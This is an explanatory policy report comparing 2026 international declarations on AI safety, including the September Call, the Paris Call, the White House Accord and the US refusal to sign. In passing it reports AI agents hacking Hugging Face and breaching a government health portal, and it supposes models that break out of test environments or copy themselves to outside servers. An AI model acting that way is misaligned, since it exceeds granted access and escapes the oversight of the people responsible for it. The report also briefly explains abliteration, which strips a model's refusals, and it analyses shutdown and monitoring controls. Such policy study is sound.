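| Region | Signatories on 21 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nordic and Baltic countries | Denmark (Mette Frederiksen), Estonia (Kristen Michal), Finland (Alexander Stubb and Petteri Orpo), Iceland (Kristrún Frostadóttir), Latvia (Edgars Rinkēvičs), Norway (Jonas Gahr Støre) |
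| Rest of Europe | Germany (Friedrich Merz), Ireland (Micheál Martin), Moldova (Maia Sandu), Netherlands (Rob Jetten), Spain (Pedro Sánchez), European Commission (Ursula von der Leyen) |
| Middle East and Central Asia | Bahrain (Abdullatif bin Rashid Al Zayani), Kazakhstan (Kassym-Jomart Tokayev), Türkiye (Hakan Fidan), United Arab Emirates (Abdullah bin Zayed Al Nahyan) |
| Africa | Kenya (William Ruto), South Africa (Cyril Ramaphosa) |
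| Asia-Pacific | Australia (Anthony Albanese), Singapore (Lawrence Wong) |
| North America | Canada (Mark Carney) |

Press counts differ mainly because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and because von der Leyen signed for an institution. DCNews and enikos.gr treated the 22 names as 22 countries. The Straits Times correctly counted Singapore, the EU and 19 others. Stanciuc took her higher figure from the version the Dutch government published on 22 September. Either a country had joined overnight, or she subtracted von der Leyen from the 22 names and overlooked the second Finn. Not all the signatories were heads of state or government, since foreign ministers signed for Bahrain, Türkiye and the Emirates.

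Eleven of the 20 countries are European, and six of those are Nordic or Baltic. No country from Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia or East Asia was on the list. The Straits Times called Singapore the only Asian signatory, which is true only if Kazakhstan and the Gulf states do not count as Asian. Only eight of the EU's 27 member states signed in their own names at the launch, and Sweden, Italy and Poland were among those that did not. Von der Leyen also signed, but the Commission president does not sign for national governments.

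Britain, South Korea, France and India, which had hosted or co-hosted the earlier AI summits, did not sign either. The Call therefore began largely outside the group of governments that had run international AI diplomacy since 2023. Canada and Germany were the only G7 members to sign as countries.

Lawrence Wong gave Singapore's reasons in a Facebook post the day after the launch. He wrote that he wanted his country to benefit from AI, but that AI's risks cross borders and no safeguard will work without international cooperation. He said governments had to keep looking for practical ways to find common ground and involve more countries. This is a natural position for a small state that depends on foreign technology, and the same reasoning applies to most of the signatories. As reporter.gr observed, the countries pressing hardest for global safeguards mainly consume AI and do not host its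 leading companies.

The two initiators, Stubb and Støre, put more emphasis on political choice. In the Finnish president's launch release, Stubb said that countries could compete over AI, cooperate or withdraw, and that cooperation was the right choice. Støre said that managing the security risks required political action.

### Who joined later

Austria joined almost at once, and its Federal Chancellery had confirmed the endorsement by 22 September, according to krone.at. Austria's endorsement may explain the Dutch count of 21 countries.

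France was absent at the launch, and by late November there was no public evidence that it had signed. Macron's government had been pressing the Security Council on AI in the same weeks, so lack of interest is an unlikely explanation. On 9 November, France launched its own text, the Paris Call.

On 28 October Stubb and Støre held a high-level online meeting on the Call. Leaders from 31 countries took part, according to the Norwegian government's account in Calea Europeană's *Dan Neculăescu* (2026), while Vindobona's *Austria and AI Governance* put attendance at nearly 30 nations. Governments could attend without endorsing the Call, so neither figure is a count of signatories. Romania, which was not on the original list, sent its foreign minister, Dan Neculăescu. He backed human oversight and common standards, raised disinformation and the military use of AI, and offered Romanian expertise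 to "thematic groups", which suggests that the initiators planned further work by subject.

Austria used the meeting to present Vienna as the seat for a UN centre on AI, where governments, scientists and companies would study the risks of advanced models and develop safety standards. Other cities were already competing to host it, Vindobona reported, although governments had so far agreed only to explore the idea. The competition could help the proposal, since a country that wants to host the centre has a reason to keep the subject on the agenda.

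The UN held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November. Lulu Ranne, a Finnish minister, said the summit had heeded the Call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed* development. She was judging her own president's initiative. The message her ministry took from the summit was that AI should be human-centric, well governed and more evenly shared, which is general enough to have come from several earlier texts.

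### The UN's response

On 16 September, before the Call was launched, UN secretary-general António Guterres named "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats, with the climate crisis and deepening inequality, and warned against a "race to the bottom on AI safety", according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). Stubb's office cited the three threats in its launch release. When Guterres welcomed the Call five days later, he repeated its third demand almost word for word but did not add a deadline, a forum or a UN body to take charge of it.

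In the same statement he welcomed a report by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The report, the panel's first thematic brief, covered AI safety and the risks from loss of human control, WAM reported. The panel described current safeguards as "unravelling" and called for governments and developers to adapt them, according to The Straits Times. The signatories do not cite the brief, and it is unclear whether the drafters had seen it. Its release on the day of the launch still helped the signatories, because an international expert body that had not signed the declaration had reached a similar diagnosis.

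Guterres also encouraged outside experts, including staff at frontier developers and AI safety institutes, to engage with the panel, which cannot demand access to models.

### Critics who wanted more, and the case for a broad text

AlgorithmWatch thought the Call was too hesitant. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, wanted existing law to be enforced and also wanted tough penalties, which the Call does not mention. He told cash.ch that the irresponsible conduct would soon end if executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions.

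The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, issued a year before the September Call, urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines, which are prohibitions on what AI systems may do or what people may use them for. Its supporters share much of the September signatories' diagnosis, arguing that some advanced systems have already behaved deceptively and harmfully and that meaningful human control will become harder to exert in the coming years. But the September signatories did not propose any red lines, which are limits that a developer can be shown to have broken.

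They also said nothing specific about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable successors. The first demand would do little to help a campaigner who thinks this is the most likely route to loss of control. A company can use a model internally to build the next one long before it releases either, so a test tied to release might come too late.

The text does not call for a pause in development either. The signatories told Politico that they wanted to concentrate on managing risks, according to enikos.gr. They therefore asked for less on speed than Amodei, Altman and Musk had about a week earlier. Støre went a little further in the launch release, saying that the most advanced models must develop at a pace that lets people keep control of them, which comes close to making speed conditional on safety. He did not explain why the text contains no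 such condition.

Clément Delangue, who was also at the UN that week, did not want a sterner message. He runs Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had attacked, and he argued that fear-based narratives lead to bad decisions about AI. He asked for more transparency from private developers and for wide distribution of open models, which anyone can download.

The drafters argued that they could build on a broad text. Stubb told Politico that he hoped to build momentum and bring more players into line, and that guardrails were in the interest of both China and the United States. To ban self-improving AI, about twenty governments would have had to agree, probably within a few weeks, on what self-improvement is and how to detect it. General wording allowed Germany, Kenya and the Emirates to sign the same text, but it also let each of them decide what compliance means. The great powers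 still stayed out, even though the signatories had not asked for a slowdown and had left the UN's role open.

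## What did the Paris Call of November 2026 add?

France launched the Paris Call on 9 November 2026, seven weeks after the September Call. Fewer governments signed it, but its main novelty is that several leading AI companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. It covers much of what the September Call demanded: evaluation, incident reports and outside scrutiny. The companies' participation probably helps explain why several of the developers' promises include a phrase that lets each company decide when the promise applies.

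### The meeting at the Élysée

President Emmanuel Macron convened the meeting at the Élysée Palace on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) had announced it three days earlier as a gathering of practitioners, researchers and people from industry. About 50 people took part, some in Paris and some by video.

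The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color summarised the French presidency's account of who took part. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom joined Macron, as did officials from the UN and the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. Executives from seven AI companies attended, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Arthur Mensch of Mistral. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and representatives of civil society also took part. The meeting continued contacts that leaders and companies had made at the G7 summit in Evian on 17 June.

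Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, also took part, but neither the United States nor China signed. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan pointed out in *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* that the list of participants included no official EU representative, despite the EU's role in setting common rules. Macron posted afterwards that he had secured commitments "from everyone" on three priorities, according to NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). He may have meant everyone who signed, since the United States had not.

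The Élysée posted the English text that same evening as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Government of the Netherlands published it the next morning as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The text is about 900 words long, nearly four times the length of the September Call. It refers to what "today's discussions" had highlighted. Officials and companies must still have settled most of the wording beforehand, because 50 people could hardly have negotiated so many careful qualifiers in one meeting. The published text does not name its drafters.

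The Paris Call is new in that heads of government and chief executives signed a single text in which each group accepts separate tasks. According to ABC Color, the French presidency presented it as the first to bring together company commitments to an international, coordinated response. It had close precedents, as ten companies joined governments in a statement on testing at Bletchley Park in 2023 and sixteen developers made safety commitments in Seoul in 2024.

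### A common framework for evaluation

Policy makers, researchers and developers first commit to establishing a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They want it to cover dangerous misuse, especially in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as risks from "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". This passage is the closest the declaration comes to the September principle that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control. The declaration does not contain that principle or the word "human".

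A common framework would be useful because each developer now decides how to test its own models and describe the results. If one company rates its model's hacking ability "high" and another rates its own "moderate", an outsider cannot tell whether the models differ or only the scales. The signatories therefore agree to publish the "non-sensitive" findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* suggested this could clarify the cryptic warnings companies often issue about their own models.

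The word "non-sensitive" excludes much of what an outsider would want to know. It is reasonable to withhold a test result that explains how a model helped somebody design a pathogen, but the signatories do not say who decides what is sensitive, so a company could also withhold a result that would embarrass it or help a competitor. The promise to publish also covers only "our evaluations", meaning those the signatories choose to carry out, and sets no minimum number or kind.

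The phrase "building on existing frameworks" has a similar effect. Many developers published their own risk frameworks after Seoul, so a common framework could end up summarizing what those documents share. The repository's contents are optional too. It "could" include test results, benchmarks and protocols for red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave).

The signatories expect the existing International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science to help make methods and results comparable across regions, but they may not all want the same degree of uniformity. After the meeting, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, called for more exchange between countries on risk assessment but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Her position is compatible with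 the text, because countries can share a test and still react differently to its result. It would be harder to reconcile with a common rule about which results should stop a model's release.

### Responsibility by role

The second commitment is to the principle that everyone involved in AI is responsible and accountable according to their role. It begins with the declaration's strongest language, in which the signatories "commit to ensure strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" throughout a model's life, under the oversight of public authorities and with independent third-party evaluation.

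However, these are standards that "competent national authorities" have established or recognised. Where a country has no such standards, companies have nothing to comply with, and most middle powers outside the EU do not legally require developers to evaluate their models. Where the law does set standards, companies already have to obey them. Because the wording includes "recognized" standards, a government can also adopt an industry standard as its own. Read literally, "competent national authorities" does not even cover the EU, where the European Commission, not a national regulator, supervises general-purpose models.

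**Developers.** The companies commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. This is one of the firmer promises because it is not qualified by "where appropriate". But the only risks it covers are those a company has already found, so a developer that tests less will have less to disclose. The companies also do not say when or to whom they will disclose this information. ABC Color reported that they had promised to inform the public, but a confidential briefing to a ministry would satisfy the wording.

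The promise on outside evaluation is much weaker than most press reports make it sound. Developers will support the evaluation of their models by qualified independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The first half of that phrase lets a company refuse whenever it considers evaluation inappropriate. The second half exempts models that carry little risk, but often nobody can know the risk is low until the model has been evaluated. The same sentence ends with "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which means that a developer need not give evaluators any more access than it already does.

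In September, twenty governments asked for mandatory testing and sufficient access for evaluators. In November, the companies signed a softer version of this request. The softer wording may have been necessary to get them to sign.

**Shutting a model down.** Developers also commit to build "fail-safe mechanisms" that can stop any model operations "within their control", even while they are still training a model or using it only in-house. This is the most important addition in the Paris Call, because the September demand for testing applied only before release. A working shutdown mechanism could have limited the damage from the summer's hacking incidents if somebody had noticed the hacking in time. Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked, signed the Paris Call alongside OpenAI.

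"Within their control" excludes copies of a model that run on other people's computers, which may be most copies of an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download. It also excludes a model that has been stolen or has copied itself to an outside server. The exception is fair, because no developer could honestly promise to switch off a machine it cannot reach. But it means the promise does not cover a model that has escaped its operators, which is the clearest case of loss of control.

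The developers give "restrictions, pauses or shutdowns" as examples of such mechanisms, so limiting what a model may do could count. They do not say what would lead them to use one. A company that built a reliable shutdown mechanism could therefore keep its promise even if it did not use it on a model that repeatedly broke out of its test environment.

**Open models and internal rules.** The developers make two further statements with weaker verbs. They "acknowledge" the danger of removing a model's safeguards. One method is abliteration, which edits a model's weights so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. They add that measures against this should preserve the benefits of open-weight development, which several signatory companies depend on. They also "recognize the importance" of internal red-teaming, continuous monitoring and reporting lines that protect a company's own researchers,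 and say they are committed to "working on" clear governance with independent oversight.

In the Paris Call, governments recognise that laws need to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders, both to protect the people affected and to give companies legal certainty. ABC Color described this as a commitment to clarify responsibility, but in the text the governments only "recognize the need" to do so, and none promised to introduce a bill. Clear liability could change companies' behaviour more than any other measure in the declaration, since a developer that expects to pay for the harm its model causes has a reason to prevent it.

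### Incident reports, early warning and whistleblowers

The third commitment is to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems. The signatories consider rapid alerts essential for keeping one failure from setting off others. They want to agree on how to classify incidents, and they want timely sharing of information about serious cyber incidents, "AI control incidents" and other early signs of serious harm. The information could pass between companies, between governments, or between companies and governments.

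The Paris Call is more specific about incidents than the September demand. Its signatories name control incidents as a separate category and include warning signs that appear before anyone is hurt. An agent that tried and failed to leave its test environment might count as such a warning sign, but the classification that would settle this does not exist yet.

But the signatories only "recognize the value of strengthening existing reporting arrangements". No company promises to report a particular kind of event within a particular number of hours. The wording on a new mechanism is weaker still. The signatories see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", and then in considering what its scope could be. The September signatories had at least assumed that an international institution was worth exploring, while the Paris signatories left open whether a mechanism would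 be useful at all.

The promise on whistleblowers differs in stating who must act and what they must provide, without the qualifier "where appropriate". Governments "commit to offer" secure and confidential channels through which employees and others can raise concerns about systemic risks without fear of legal or professional retaliation. Whistleblowers must have "reasonable grounds", a common condition in such schemes. To keep this promise, some governments would have to change employment law and set aside confidentiality agreements in certain cases, because a secure channel does not prevent an employer from dismissing someone who uses it.

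The channels could matter most for the stages of development that outsiders cannot see. If a company ignores a warning during training, its own staff may be the only people who know. But most OpenAI and Anthropic employees work in the United States, where a Norwegian or Canadian law has limited power to protect them.

### Who signed, and who did not

The first reports and the official Dutch text differ on how many countries signed. Al Bayan named six: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Stanciuc (2026) named the same six in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. The Government of the Netherlands lists nine, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

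The leaders of those three countries all attended the meeting. They may have confirmed their signatures after the first list had gone to the press. Or a Dutch official could have copied the wrong list, since the nine countries on the Dutch list are exactly France and the eight whose leaders attended.

The first explanation is more likely. The Dutch government, itself a signatory, states that all nine signed on 9 November, and Global News also counted Japan among the initial supporters. Stanciuc's article appeared about nine hours after the Dutch page, but she listed the same six countries as the first reports and may have relied on the older list. Against this, Libnanews reported that Finnish President Alexander Stubb had confirmed his country's support for the declaration, but mentioned only the participation and proposals of the British and Japanese prime ministers. Nine is still the best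 figure, although the evidence is better for Japan than for Britain and Sierra Leone, which only the Dutch list names as signatories.

The company lists differ by only one name. The Dutch list has nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Stanciuc counted ten because she included Sakana AI, a Japanese developer, which may have joined during the day on 10 November. Executives from only seven companies attended the meeting, so at least two companies signed without sending an executive.

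Stanciuc noted that Google and Meta had not signed. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer is on either list. Three years earlier, Google DeepMind and Meta had both joined the Bletchley statement on testing, so their absence was a step back.

The list of signatories also includes fewer frontier developers than its length suggests. Black Forest Labs makes image models, Synthesia makes videos with AI-generated presenters, and Hugging Face mainly hosts models that others have built. Mistral and Cohere probably fall below California's threshold for frontier developers. The promises on disclosure and shutdown apply to "developers of frontier models", a term the signatories do not define. On a strict reading, these promises may bind few signatories beyond OpenAI, Anthropic and perhaps Microsoft.

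Researchers are among those who commit to the common framework and to information sharing, but the Dutch list includes none. Stanciuc reported that LawZero, Bengio's AI safety organisation, was among the research groups supporting the declaration, and Al Bayan wrote that civil society organisations had signed.

Five of the nine governments had also signed the September Call: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. The other four, France, Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone, were not on its launch list. The Paris Call has more support inside the G7, with four members compared with two in September, but much less outside it. Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and Germany signed the September Call but not the Paris Call.

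Some of the governments also have a stake in the companies they would oversee. Shortly before the meeting, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney announced that his government would invest $1.6 billion in Cohere, Global News reported. Cohere is a signatory, so Canada would be investing in a company that it should help hold to its promises.

The Call remains open to new signatories, so both totals may have grown since 10 November.

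### The objection that there are no shared limits

The French AI safety group CeSIA said the Paris Call lacked teeth, Stanciuc reported. She identified the lack of shared risk limits as the central gap. Under such limits, every signatory would agree not to train, use or release a model above a set level of danger until the signatory had reduced the risk.

Without one, the common framework could work as planned and change very little. Suppose two companies run the same test, find that their models can break into a well-defended network without help, and publish the non-sensitive results in the same format. If one company then withholds its model and the other releases it, both have kept their promises. The public would have learned something useful, but neither company would have had to stop.

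The signatories could reasonably argue that agreeing on tests first may be the quickest route to agreeing on limits, because governments and companies cannot apply a common limit while each developer measures danger in its own way. But ministers in Seoul in May 2024 had already hoped to have proposals for thresholds ready by the following February, and the Paris signatories did not set a new date for limits, or even one for the tests. Libnanews noted that the French presidency's communiqué specified no timetable or sanctions.

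Macron closed his post after the meeting by saying that "the commitment of everyone" would guarantee safety. CeSIA criticizes this reliance on goodwill, though Macron was not replying to the group.

Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs the Centre for Law, Technology and Society at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that the statement was what was needed but would never work without regulators and people to follow it up, because earlier voluntary standards had not worked. He conceded that a non-binding statement signals how the Carney government approaches AI. But he criticised what the government had not done at home, where it had also chosen a voluntary agreement with AI companies on noise and pollution from data centres.

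### Six rounds of declarations compared

In the table, deadlines and thresholds are those for safety measures. The Seoul row combines the leaders' and ministers' texts.

| Text | Wording on control | Who must act | Deadline | Threshold | Verification | Sanction | Great powers that joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | "issues of control"; "appropriate human oversight" | Governments; developers encouraged | None | None | None | None | United States and China |
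| Seoul, May 2024 | Models that may "evade human oversight" | Governments, working with companies and researchers | Hoped for proposals by the next summit | Planned | None | None | United States |
| Paris, February 2025 | None | Participating governments | None | None | None | None | China |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | None | Governments and industry, voluntarily | None | None | None | None | United States and China |
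| September Call, 2026 | AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" | Companies, governments and UN members | None | Mentioned but undefined | A task for a possible institution | None | Neither |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | "loss of control" as a risk to evaluate | Governments, developers and researchers, with some separate tasks | None | None | Called urgent, with no method | None | Neither |

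The Bletchley Declaration remains the only text on human control of AI that both great powers have joined. None of the six rounds produced a sanction or gave anyone the authority to decide that a signatory had broken its commitments.

The firmest political commitments now in force are few, and nearly all come from the Paris Call. Its nine governments have committed to provide channels for whistleblowers. Its frontier developers have committed to disclose capabilities and known risks and to build ways of shutting down models they control. Governments and companies together have agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format. The rest is mostly principles, offers of cooperation and plans to consider further steps. None of these texts commits a government or company to stop developing a model if it reaches a defined level of danger.

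The Paris Call ranks low on obligation and delegation, like the September Call, and somewhat higher on precision. Its signatories gained that precision by dropping the September Call's principle of human control and its proposal for an institution. Finland and Norway signed both texts, so they presumably see them as complementary. A country that signed only the Paris Call has accepted more practical tasks but has not endorsed the principle of human control.

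Outsiders can check some of this. Anyone can see whether a public repository exists, and an employee can find out whether a government has opened a confidential channel. But outsiders cannot easily check the promise that bears most directly on loss of control, because only a developer's staff and any evaluators it admits can see whether the developer can shut down a model during training and whether it does so when it should.

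## Why does the United States decline to sign?

No American official is known to have commented on the September Call. President Donald Trump rejected international control of AI at the UN General Assembly the day after the launch, but press accounts of his speech do not report that he named the Call. The text that Finland's president published does not explain why any country is missing. The reasons below are therefore the Trump administration's reasons for opposing global AI rules in general, which may or may not be why it stayed out of the Call.

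### What American officials have said

| Date | Who and where | What they said or did |
|---|---|---|
| 11 February 2025 | Vice President JD Vance, AI Action Summit, Paris | Warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry" |
| 24 September 2025 | Michael Kratsios, White House science adviser, UN Security Council | Rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" |
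| February 2026 | US delegation, UN General Assembly | Voted against the appointments to the UN's scientific panel on AI |
| 20 February 2026 | Kratsios, AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | "We totally reject global governance of AI" |
| 21 September 2026 | Trump, on social media | "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" |
| 22 September 2026 | Trump, UN General Assembly | Rejected "any attempt" at a "globalist scheme" to control AI |

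In Paris, Vance said that countries would win the future of AI by building, not by "hand-wringing about safety". He also complained that foreign governments were putting more pressure on American technology companies, citing European laws on online platforms and personal data. So he was objecting partly to existing rules that had little to do with loss of control.

Kratsios used the argument against international bodies. The United States acted on his position most clearly in February 2026, when the General Assembly voted on the 40 members of the scientific panel. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting no. An American diplomat, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". That is a strong charge against a body that can only summarise evidence. No country had forced a vote when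 the Assembly created the panel six months earlier.

Trump's speech in September 2026 was broader. Tulsa Today's *President Trump At The UN* (2026) printed selected quotations, including "There is no global government", which came from a sentence about taxes. Hindustan Times' *‘No human right to illegal immigration’* presented his remarks on AI and migration as parts of a single argument about sovereignty, that the United States should not surrender authority over its policies to international institutions.

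Trump also objected on economic grounds, saying he would not "stifle growth" of something bigger than the industrial revolution, according to *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency. He added that the government would watch AI closely through the Department of Justice. Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’* quotes him as accepting that every major new technology "brings challenges". But he dismissed the gravest warnings, saying they came from people who had once predicted that global warming would kill everyone within twelve years.

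Secretary of State Marco Rubio put the position more carefully. He said the country has to protect itself if AI causes harm, but "we cannot afford to not be at the leading edge of AI", as quoted in Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*. He thought the technology would arrive whatever Washington did, so America should lead and benefit.

### The texts Washington did accept

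Under President Joe Biden, the United States endorsed the Bletchley and Seoul texts and sponsored the UN General Assembly's first resolution on safe and trustworthy AI. It has accepted only one of the four declarations issued since Trump's return, the one from New Delhi.

The United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration, according to the official list of participants, although Kratsios rejected global governance outright in his speech there. The endorsement is compatible with his position because the declaration's measures are voluntary and leave much to industry.

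The change of president accounts for much of the difference between the American choices in 2024 and 2025. Within Trump's term, a plausible dividing line is whether a text promotes an international body. In February 2025 the participants in Paris reaffirmed the plan for the UN's scientific panel and dialogue, and in September 2026 the signatories proposed to explore an institution. The New Delhi text suited the Trump administration, which wanted companies and national governments to decide for themselves. Legal force cannot explain the American choices, since none of these texts is binding. Nor can China's participation, since the United States signed with China at Bletchley and New Delhi and without it in Seoul.

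The Paris Call of November 2026 does not fit this pattern well. Its signatories leave safety standards to national authorities and propose no new institution. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign. It may have objected to the "strict compliance" with safety standards that the signatories promised, or to joining a French initiative, but no public evidence supports either explanation. With only four texts to compare, this one exception is enough to leave open why the United States declines to sign.

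### Competition with China

On the day Finland and Norway launched the Call, Trump posted about winning AI. He added that the United States was ahead of China and everyone else and that he meant to keep it there.

The serious argument behind the slogan is that, until somebody can verify compliance in both countries, a shared declaration may restrain mainly the side that is easier to watch. Journalists, shareholders, congressional committees and outspoken employees all watch American developers, so breaking a public promise to test every model would hurt an American company. A Chinese developer could break the same promise with much less risk of exposure. If the lead in AI also brings a military advantage, even a delay of a few months could matter.

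But neither Call would impose much of a delay. The September signatories want tests before release, and these take time, but a company may keep training its next model during testing. The Trump administration accepts such delays for its own purposes, since it has asked companies to wait for an American security review before they share models with Britain.

A government that fears China will cheat has a reason to help design ways to verify compliance, and verification is one of the tasks the September signatories want an institution to be able to perform. Trump appears reluctant to help. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported his refusal within days of a summit at which he and President Xi Jinping had made some progress on the subject.

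### Authority over American companies

Of the objections, the one about sovereignty fits the September Call best. Anews reported that Støre compared the institution in the Call's third demand to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has inspectors.

Most of the companies such a body would supervise are American. Nearly all the governments that would vote on its rules have no frontier developer, so they would share the safety benefits while American firms bore most of the burden. Inspectors might also learn trade secrets, or details of a model's hacking abilities that a hostile state would want. International bodies can also grow, so an American official might reasonably think that the time to object is before an institution exists, while governments are only exploring the idea.

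The objection does not apply to the rest of the text. The first demand gives foreign officials no power over companies. The United States could meet the second, on common standards and incident reports, and still make every decision about its own companies. Even the third demand is an invitation to negotiate, and Washington could argue for narrow powers or an institution outside the UN, or leave the talks.

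The nuclear comparison also supports the case for signing, because it shows that an American government can accept inspection on terms it has helped to write. The United States helped found the International Atomic Energy Agency and, though a nuclear-weapon state, voluntarily opens civilian facilities to the agency's inspectors, except for sites of direct importance to national security. A similar exemption would be harder to define for AI, because the same model can write a company's emails and break into a foreign network.

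### The cost of rules

Vance feared that regulation would come too early. Nobody can yet say with confidence which tests predict dangerous behaviour, so a rule that requires today's tests could waste effort on the wrong ones and be hard to change. Large companies can also afford compliance better than small ones. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection and competition agency, has warned that corporations may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that give them a regulatory "moat" against competitors. The law firm Baker Botts describes his warning in its summary, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

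Roytburg (2026) pointed out in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic went to the UN to ask for the oversight that Trump had just rejected. This is embarrassing for the administration, but Ferguson's point offers an explanation. If regulation would hurt these companies, it is strange that they want it, unless they expect it to hurt their rivals more. Their request is therefore weaker evidence for regulation than it first appears, though it counts against the claim that testing would ruin the industry.

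The September Call creates no mandatory global testing regime, as Hindustan Times noted, so the innovation argument against it has to rest on what governments might later build on the text. Few small companies can afford to train frontier models, but a badly drafted definition of "frontier model" could cover more firms than the signatories intended.

Trump's comparison with climate predictions does not address the signatories' text, which puts incidents that had already happened ahead of warnings about the future. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* reports that Australian officials disclosed another incident on 23 September, in which an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal in June.

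### The White House Accord of 29 September 2026

Trump called his alternative to regulation "tremendous self-policing". Eight days after Finland and Norway launched the September Call, he brought technology leaders to the White House to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the name he now prefers for AI). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined. They agreed to meet regularly, establish safety standards and set up four layers of control, which Baker Botts describes.

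The first layer is internal controls during training and deployment. Companies are to track whether their models behave as intended in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure that models do not hack into systems or use them in unintended ways. In the second, internal teams check that the monitoring works and fix the problems they find. Third-party auditors then assess whether the controls and detection systems work. Finally, an independent committee of each company's board reviews the internal and external audit reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

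| | White House Accord | First demand of the September Call |
|---|---|---|
| When companies check | During training and deployment | Before release |
| Outside scrutiny | Auditors assess whether internal controls work | Qualified evaluators assess risks, with sufficient access |
| Openness | Not one of the four layers | "Transparent safety protocols" |
| Who acts on a bad result | An independent board committee | Not stated |
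| Legal force | None | None |

The companies promised more than the September signatories had asked for in two ways. Their controls already apply during training, and someone is responsible for acting when an audit finds problems, even if that person sits on the company's own board.

The overlap on outside scrutiny is smaller than it looks. An auditor of controls examines whether the company runs its checks properly, while an evaluator tests the model itself and may find a danger the company never thought to check for. A developer with well-run but badly chosen tests could therefore pass the audit and still release a dangerous model. The Accord also gives foreign governments no role, so they would have to trust auditors and directors whose reports they might never see.

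The Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding". Baker Botts reports doubts about how strict and clear the controls are, and notes that they do not seem to apply to the wider industry. However, a company that announces such controls but does not run them might face a claim of deceptive conduct under existing American law. The FTC is investigating possible unfair or deceptive practices at several leading AI companies, and a new White House task force, with Ferguson as a vice chair, is considering how liability laws could apply to them.

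The best part of the American case is that the government hosting the companies can compel their executives to testify, obtain their documents and take them to court, which no group of middle powers can do. It also got signatures within days from six of the most important companies. Only two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, later signed the Paris Call. On this view, a declaration by countries with no jurisdiction over the companies adds little, and existing law already covers the worst conduct.

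The weakness of liability is that it works mainly after the damage is done. If the harm is as large as some of the companies' own executives fear, a lawsuit may come too late to help. The Accord also depends on the goodwill of companies that compete with each other and of an administration that regards their growth as a national goal. The Accord is a reason to think a declaration unnecessary, but it does not prevent the United States from signing one, since nothing in it conflicts with the September Call. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, called the administration and its allies "lonely" in insisting that development must accelerate without ground rules from governments.

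### The request about Britain's testing institute

On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. A British official later confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Nobody has published the request, so its exact terms, including any time limit, are unknown.

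The senior official said Washington wanted to review the models and secure American systems before partners received them, and described this as the policy for every new frontier model. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes the official's reason, "Because they're American companies".

A model that is good at finding security flaws can find them in American power grids and government departments, so it makes sense to look for those flaws before more people have access. Britain is a close ally, but each additional organisation with access increases the risk of a leak. A short delay to repair the most serious flaws would be easy to defend and compatible with British testing before release.

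The length of the delay depends partly on the American testers. The government's testing centre, part of the Commerce Department, had only a few dozen technical staff and no permanent director, according to Enikos's Greek account of Politico's story. The number of models it had to evaluate was growing, and Congress and the White House were pushing to give it more resources. If American tests finish only when a model is ready for sale, British testers will lose the weeks in which their findings could still change the product.

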